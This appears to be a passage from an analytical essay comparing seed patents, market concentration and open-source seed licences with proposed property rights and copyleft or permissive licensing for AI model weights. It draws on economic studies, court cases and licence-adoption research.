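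Seed prices peaked three years before the first of the 2017 and 2018 mergers closed, so those mergers did not cause the large rise in prices. Earlier takeovers are a more plausible cause. Monsanto's share of maize seed sales rose from 11 percent in 2000–03 to 34 percent in 2008–11, while prices were climbing fast. But Monsanto was also selling more seed with valuable traits in those years, which would have raised both its share and the average price. A 2018 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covering the United States and Europe, found no significant link between concentration and seed prices for field crops.

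The OECD also found that concentration had no clear effect on how quickly new field crop varieties appeared in Europe, where farmers grow very few engineered crops. The European Commission's *Supporting innovation in the EU bioeconomy through intellectual property protection* (2025) describes a European industry with many small and medium-sized breeders and a few large international firms. According to the study, patents on gene-edited plants may raise licensing costs for the small breeders in the future. Europe's experience so far suggests that a concentrated seed market is less harmful when a company can't also own an essential trait.

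In the United States, patents and concentration are harder to separate because patents helped cause the takeovers. A company can sell a gene to farmers only inside a seed, so firms with valuable traits bought firms with good varieties and dealer networks. Companies with large patent portfolios also license traits to each other, which can greatly reduce or eliminate the royalties they pay, according to MacDonald and colleagues. A newcomer with nothing to trade has to pay in full. By 2009, soybeans with traits that Monsanto owned or licensed covered 95 percent of American soybean land, far more than the company's share of seed sales.

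Regulation added a cost that small firms could rarely afford. A 2011 survey for the industry by the consultancy Phillips McDougall put the average cost of bringing a new engineered trait to market at $136 million, of which about $35 million, or roughly a quarter, went on regulatory tests and approvals. Even at that share, regulation would have favoured large companies, because approving a trait costs the same however much seed is sold with it.

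Economists have not clearly established how much each of these causes contributed to the price rise. Moscona estimates that patents raised seed spending by about 10 percent in the most exposed counties, far less than the 463 percent rise in price. But this estimate leaves out much of the effect of patents, because companies also sold patented traits in maize, which is in the comparison group. The most likely explanation is that patented traits caused most of the price increase, part of which was payment for a better product, and that takeovers and regulatory costs made it harder for competitors to bring the price down.

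### When the patent runs out

Few farmers benefited when the patent on the first Roundup Ready soybeans expired in 2015. The University of Arkansas released a variety with the trait that farmers could replant without paying a fee, but most farmers had switched to Monsanto's second version, which newer patents covered.

Regulatory approvals can also hinder generic seed after a patent expires. Each country that grows an engineered crop must approve the trait, and countries that import the harvest may require approval too. The patent holder or a licensee normally pays to keep those approvals in force. Once the patent expires, the original owner has little reason to keep paying, and a small seed company may not be able to afford the cost. If approvals lapse, nobody can sell the seed or the harvest in those countries. In 2023, MacDonald and colleagues still thought it unclear whether generic versions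 of the early traits would reach the market.

One seed company, Latham Quality, blames Bayer for the delay. The company alleges in an antitrust lawsuit that Bayer made developing an off-patent glyphosate-resistant maize too difficult, according to DTN Progressive Farmer's *Bayer Asks Court to Throw Out Latham Antitrust Case* (2026). Bayer asked the judge in July to dismiss the case.

Pesticides give a better-documented example. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission and ten states accused Corteva and Syngenta of using loyalty programmes with distributors to keep cheaper generic products out after the companies' patents had expired. DTN Progressive Farmer's *Corteva to Pay $35M to 12 States, End Crop Loyalty Program* (2026) reports that Corteva agreed in September 2026 to pay $35 million to twelve states and end its programme. T in the formula above is therefore sometimes longer than the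 patent's legal life.

### Do AI developers need a stronger right?

Researchers have not run Moscona's kind of test on AI models, so the comparison with seed is an inference. The leading AI developers resemble maize breeders more than wheat breeders. They sell answers and keep the weights, much as a maize breeder sells hybrid seed and keeps the inbred parents. If patents on hybrids added almost nothing to a seed company's value, a new property right in weights that never leave the owner's servers would probably do little for these developers either.

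Spending on AI supports this view. Developers have no patents on their weights and doubtful copyright in them, yet investors bought about $81 billion of shares in Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", Associated Press). "New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months" (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Some of those chips run models instead of training them, and spending might have grown faster with a stronger right. But it is hard to argue that the leading developers lack a reason to invest.

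The case for a right is stronger for open-weight models, whose developers are in the wheat breeder's position. Anyone who has the file can run it for customers without paying the developer, unless a licence requires payment. Even so, developers keep releasing strong models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. The gap depends on the task, and Epoch AI (October 2026), in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber", found a longer one for cybersecurity.

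Supporters of a new right could read the same figures as a warning. A wheat breeder has a head start of about ten years, whereas a closed model's developer may have only three months before customers can download something comparable. If that lead shrinks further, developers may struggle to recover the cost of training, and investors may stop funding it.

But a right in weights would not lengthen the lead. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, trains its own models and does not need a copy of anyone else's weights. Even if it also learned from Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, it copied no weights. To slow such a rival, legislators would have to give developers a right over their models' answers or abilities. That would restrict far more people, including researchers who study the answers and developers whose training data contains them by accident. In the formula, lost uses would grow much faster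 than the number of new models.

The right would help most against a thief or someone who received a leaked file, because a developer could sue over copies that came with no licence, as Monsanto did over the beans that Bowman bought from a grain elevator. Trade secret claims already cover much of this gap in the law while the weights are secret, and a person who steals weights and runs them in another country may be out of reach under either law.

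A better argument for the right is that secrecy has drawbacks too, as Moscona acknowledges for other industries. Rival developers repeat each other's expensive work, and outsiders can't build on it. Legislators could protect only developers who publish their weights, much as a patent applicant must disclose an invention. A developer could then collect royalties from every large company that ran its model commercially, whether or not the company had accepted a licence. But the developers with the most valuable secrets would have the least reason to publish. Developers who already publish would gain a new right without changing what they do, and their users would pay for it.

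Any such right should last a year or two, not the twenty years of a seed patent. Developers replace their best models so quickly that they would still get nearly all the benefit of a longer right, and users would lose access for much less time.

The seed industry also gives reason to worry about who would own rights over model weights. Training costs already limit how many companies can build a leading model. If those companies also held property rights, they could license them to each other on easy terms and charge newcomers full price, as the owners of seed traits have been able to do. Open-weight models now make this harder, because a start-up that dislikes a leading developer's prices can download a model only a few months older.

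Governments that want more open-weight models can also pay for them directly. Before 1970, public institutions did most American crop breeding apart from hybrid maize, and seed companies mainly multiplied and sold the results. Public institutions still held 42 percent of the plant variety certificates issued for wheat between 2001 and 2021. Farmers get publicly bred varieties cheaply, but taxpayers pay for the failures. Keeping up with the leading AI developers would also cost a government far more than it ever spent on wheat.

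## Can openness be made to last?

After 1985, an American seed company could cross a publicly bred variety with one of its own and patent a plant from the cross. Developers who publish model weights face a similar problem, because anyone can download a model, improve it and keep the improved version private. Programmers dealt with this problem in the 1980s by inventing a type of licence called copyleft. Plant breeders later tried to apply the idea to seed, and a few AI developers have applied it to models.

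### How copyleft works

Copyright normally lets the author of a program forbid others to copy or change it. A copyleft licence permits both, provided that anyone who distributes a changed version does so under the same licence. Suppose a programmer publishes a text editor under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known licence of this kind, and a company adds a spelling checker. The company can sell the result at any price, but it must give its customers the source code and let them copy, change and resell it. Under a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, the company would only have to include the original notice and could keep its additions secret.

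Copyleft binds people who never agreed to it, because a company that ignores the condition infringes the programmer's copyright. A US federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for an open-source licence in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Often the threat of a lawsuit is enough. In 2003 programmers found that a popular Linksys router ran on Linux, which is under the GPL. Linksys then published the router's source code, and other people wrote better software for it.

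The duty usually arises only when someone distributes the program. A company that runs a changed version on its own servers can keep the changes secret, unless the author chose a stricter licence that also covers use over a network.

### The seed pledge

A group in Wisconsin founded the Open Source Seed Initiative in 2012 because they objected to a few companies controlling most commercial seed. They wanted anyone to be able to grow, sell and breed from their varieties, as long as the offspring stayed free too. Copyright does not cover seed, so they needed another legal basis. A patent would have worked, since its owner can set conditions for every later user, but patents are expensive and temporary, and the group opposed patents on seed. A contract costs little, but people must be able to read it and agree to it. A full licence would not fit on a seed packet, and it would have had to accompany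 every handful of beans that one gardener gave another.

Cambia, a non-profit organisation, had already developed and patented new ways of inserting genes into plants and offered them on open terms. *Open Source Seed, a Revolution in Breeding or Yet Another Attack* (Louwaars, 2019) reports that this did not significantly reduce the use of commercial licences for the established method. A sound legal basis therefore does not guarantee that people will choose the open version.

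The Wisconsin group settled on a two-sentence pledge. Buyers may use the seed in any way they choose. In return, they promise not to restrict anyone else's use of the seed or its offspring, by patents or other means, and to pass the pledge on with the seed. The group released its first 37 varieties in 2014. By 2025 it had more than 550, and its members included 50 breeders and 72 seed companies.

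The pledge has no legal force, so a company could cross a pledged lettuce with its own and patent the result. It could not validly patent the pledged lettuce itself, because that is already on public sale. Supporters also argue that corporate lawyers, who dislike doubts about ownership, steer breeders away from pledged seed. That is plausible but hard to check, since nobody records the crosses that a company decided against. The group has begun sequencing the DNA of its varieties so that it can at least identify them in a company's products.

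### A German licence with legal force

The German association Agrecol wanted a licence it could enforce, so in 2017 it began attaching a contract to bags of seed, starting with a tomato bred by a university and a wheat from a biodynamic breeder. Anyone who opens the bag accepts the terms, which allow any use but require the same freedom for all later generations of the seed. Another clause lets Agrecol pursue a breach at any point in the chain, even if it did not supply the seed.

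Monsanto used similar contracts, and Louwaars points out that campaign groups had objected when large companies put them on seed. He also cites a legal analysis that found many uncertainties about enforcing such contracts in Germany. The biggest weakness is probably that if a farmer breaks the contract by giving a neighbour seed without the label, the neighbour isn't bound by it. When Bowman bought unlabelled soybeans from a grain elevator, Monsanto could still rely on its patent, but Agrecol has no patent.

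Agrecol would also have to discover the breach. DNA tests can suggest that a breeder used a licensed plant, though how reliably depends on the crop and the breeding method. Rules implementing a UN agreement on genetic resources require European breeders to record where their breeding material came from, but the public can't see those records. The licence is still likely to influence seed companies, which read contracts and have reputations to protect.

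### The objections from plant breeding

Louwaars, who directs the Dutch seed trade association Plantum, objects mainly on the grounds of the breeder's exemption. A breeder who uses a variety under the German licence cannot protect the offspring without breaking the contract, so breeders who depend on income from protected varieties have to avoid such varieties. Louwaars concludes that copyleft would shrink the pool of breeding material, as patents have done. Varieties released without any protection do not cause this problem.

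Supporters of open-source seed reply that a company can breed from unprotected varieties and close off the results. Their licence lets breeders use a variety and sell what they produce from it, but not exclude others. This reply is stronger in the United States, where patents override the breeder's exemption, than in Europe, where the exemption already lets breeders use most varieties as parents. Louwaars accepts that American patents explain why the movement began there. For now, there are too few open-source varieties for many commercial breeders to lose much by avoiding them.

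His second objection, that open-source seed leaves breeding without funds, is harder to answer. Anyone may multiply and sell an open variety, so a copier with no breeding expenses can undercut the breeder who spent years developing it. Louwaars estimates that European companies invest about 15 percent of their seed sales in breeding, and that Dutch vegetable breeders alone spend at least €300 million a year. Europe tried weaker arrangements before it created plant breeders' rights. Germany gave breeders the exclusive use of a seal for "original seed", and the Netherlands shared out a small levy on certified seed potatoes. Neither gave breeders a reasonable income, and governments in many countries took over much of the breeding of the main crops.

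Open-source groups rely on project grants, the time of salaried academics, and seed sales. In the United States, some breeders earn money by being first to market, either by selling seed from a new cross before it has become uniform or by giving one seed company an exclusive first release. The initiative also encourages voluntary royalties, but it has attracted few breeders from universities or larger companies, mainly because it can't promise them an income. Organic cereal breeding in Germany and Switzerland, which faces similar difficulties, got 52 percent of its money from non-profit organisations in 2013 and only 12 percent from royalties.

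Bioleft, an Argentine group, compromised so that public breeders who need exclusive sales could take part. Two of its three licences forbid recipients to multiply the seed for sale. These licences come close to an ordinary plant breeder's right, except that the seed's offspring must remain available for breeding.

MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists in the Philippines, has the most impressive output. It says it has bred 1,299 new rice varieties, 506 of them with farmers' participation. The count shows that farmers can breed in quantity without royalties, though not how well the varieties yield. This approach suits crops that farmers can improve by crossing and selecting in their own fields, but it could hardly cover the cost of bringing an engineered trait to market.

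### Copyleft for models

Model weights have the same legal gap as seed. US copyright probably does not cover them, so a developer would have to enforce copyleft as a contract. Open-source licences are poorly suited to that because, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* explains, they work as public grants of permission that need no acceptance, whereas a contract needs some form of consent.

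The seed group's pledge would not fill the gap either, though this comparison is an inference. The pledge bars people from restricting others' use of seed, so it addresses patents, the main way of closing off a new plant. But AI developers close off an improved model by not publishing its weights. Copyleft for models therefore has to require people to publish weights and settle which models the requirement covers. Fine-tuned versions are an obvious case, but distilled models and products that combine several models are harder to decide.

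Under ordinary copyleft terms, Cursor could have kept Composer 2 private even if copyright covered weights, because its customers received only answers from a server. To prevent this, Moonshot would have needed a stricter licence that covers use over a network.

Few developers use copyleft for models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found copyleft licences on 0.6 percent of about 605,000 licensed models and permissive licences on 63 percent. The table compares the main choices.

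| Terms | Who may use the model | What anyone sharing it must pass on | Must published improvements stay open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence (MIT, Apache) | Anyone, for any purpose | The licence and notices | No |
| Community licence (Llama 4) | Most people, with a size limit and banned uses | Meta's agreement | No |
| OpenMDW | Anyone, for any purpose | The licence and notices | No |
| Copyleft (GPL) | Anyone, for any purpose | The same licence and the source code | Yes, if copyright covers weights |

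Community licences resemble copyleft because their terms are meant to follow every copy. But those terms impose the developer's restrictions, and they let a company that improves Llama keep its version to itself. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) found that Llama 3.2 failed the Open Source Definition, the standard for open-source software, partly because of Meta's user limit and banned uses. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget in *A legal minefield* that custom licences carry a legal risk that real open-source licences do not, partly because their drafting is unclear.

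### A licence written for models

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports shared software projects, wrote a licence called OpenMDW with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. According to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025), software licences were never designed for models, and community licences shut out some users. The Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 on 28 May, and the chip maker Nvidia adopted it for four families of models.

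OpenMDW deals with uncertain ownership by granting permission under any copyright, patent, database right or trade secret in the model, its data, its documentation and its software, so a user does not need to know which of these rights exists. It places no restrictions on the model's outputs. Anyone who passes the model on must keep the licence text and notices. A user who sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model loses the permission, unless the suit responds to one that the other side began. This suits a developer who wants to give the model away, because permission is useful even if it turns out to have been unnecessary, but the licence does not require improved versions to stay open.

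In August, Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, asked the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the Open Source Definition and is separate from the seed group, to approve the licence. Dolan, a Linux Foundation executive, knew of no AI model licence submitted before it. The lawyer Pamela Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, objected that a user could lose the permission, and perhaps a whole business, for failing to perform "an impossible task". She apparently meant the clause that makes users responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, which is a serious concern for a company that can't inspect the training data. The discussion was still going on at the end of August.

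The Open Source Initiative also publishes the Open Source AI Definition, which is a standard, not a licence. To meet it, a developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and must release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, do not meet the training data requirement. The definition allows copyleft terms but does not require them. It also leaves open whether weights need a licence at all, since they "may be free by their nature".

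### Whether the terms survive

Hugging Face shows which models derive from which, so researchers can track how licences change from a model to its derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on the site. The licence changed in 15 percent of the 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones. Google's licence for Gemma, for example, required people to pass on its terms with any derived model, but developers who changed the licence on a Gemma descendant most often chose Apache or MIT.

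Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. But a new label cannot grant rights that the uploader doesn't have, so a company that relies on it could still be breaking Google's terms. The study also sampled only published models. It misses companies that improve an open model and keep the result private, so it can't show how often openness ends.

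Licence terms disappear more often when developers build models into applications. Jewitt and colleagues linked models to the GitHub projects that used them and found a licence conflict in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links. Only 0.4 percent of projects that used a model with an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, had a licence of the same kind. Among projects that used a model with a copyleft licence, 25.3 percent had a copyleft licence themselves.

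The conflict rate depends heavily on the rules the researchers applied. Under two older sets of rules, written mainly for ordinary software, only 1.1 and 3.2 percent of the same links had conflicts. Jewitt and colleagues reasonably counted AI-specific duties that the older rules did not cover, but their figure probably overstates the breaches. Many applications contain only a line of code that downloads the model from Hugging Face. Their developers do not distribute the model, so they may have no duties to its owner under terms that apply to distribution.

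The copyleft figure is more informative because only about 6 percent of project licences in the study were copyleft. Developers who used copyleft models therefore chose such licences about four times as often as others did, though some of them may already have preferred copyleft.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) tested compliance with the easiest licence condition, keeping the notice. Only 3.2 percent of models with permissive labels included both the licence text and a copyright notice. When a model did include them, only 5.75 percent of the applications that used it kept the notice. Yet 74.2 percent of the applications had complete licence paperwork for their own code. Developers evidently know how to meet these conditions but don't think of applying them to models. They would probably comply no better with a copyleft condition,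 which demands much more than copying a text file, unless someone enforced it.

Hosting sites can do some of that enforcing. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Its staff cited the model's political use, which had broken one component's custom licence. The site did not need to prove that copyright covered the component, because it controls what it hosts. The same power could help enforce copyleft to a point, since Hugging Face can remove a published model with the wrong licence, but it can't make a company publish a model kept on the company's own servers.

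### What an open file already secures

An open-weight model needs less protection than an open seed variety in one respect, because a stored file does not die out. Nobody can take Kimi K2.5 away from the people who downloaded it. It remained available after Cursor built a private product on it, but the public did not get Cursor's improvement.

Improved versions matter more for models than for seed, because models go out of date much faster. Supporters of copyleft can therefore argue that a permanent right to an old model is worth little if companies keep the best later versions private.

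The argument has two weaknesses. Copyleft might drive companies away from open models, as Louwaars expects it to drive commercial breeders away from open seed. If Moonshot's licence had required Cursor to publish Composer 2, Cursor would have had good reason to build on a different model. Copyleft also binds those who receive a model, not its developer, so Moonshot could keep its next model private whatever licence it had put on the last one.

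Information about the training data might do more to keep a line of models open, because others could then continue it without the original developer. Nobel and colleagues argue that nobody outside Meta could have built a true successor to Llama 2, since Meta withheld the data. Cursor's heavy retraining of Kimi suggests that they underestimated what a company can do with weights alone, but Cursor still had to accept Moonshot's design and could not correct flaws in the original data.

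Rebuilding a model from its data also costs more than most users could afford. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, finds the same difficulty with running one, because the data, computers and expertise are concentrated in few places. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which certifies open technology that serves development, has certified software and datasets but so far no AI system.
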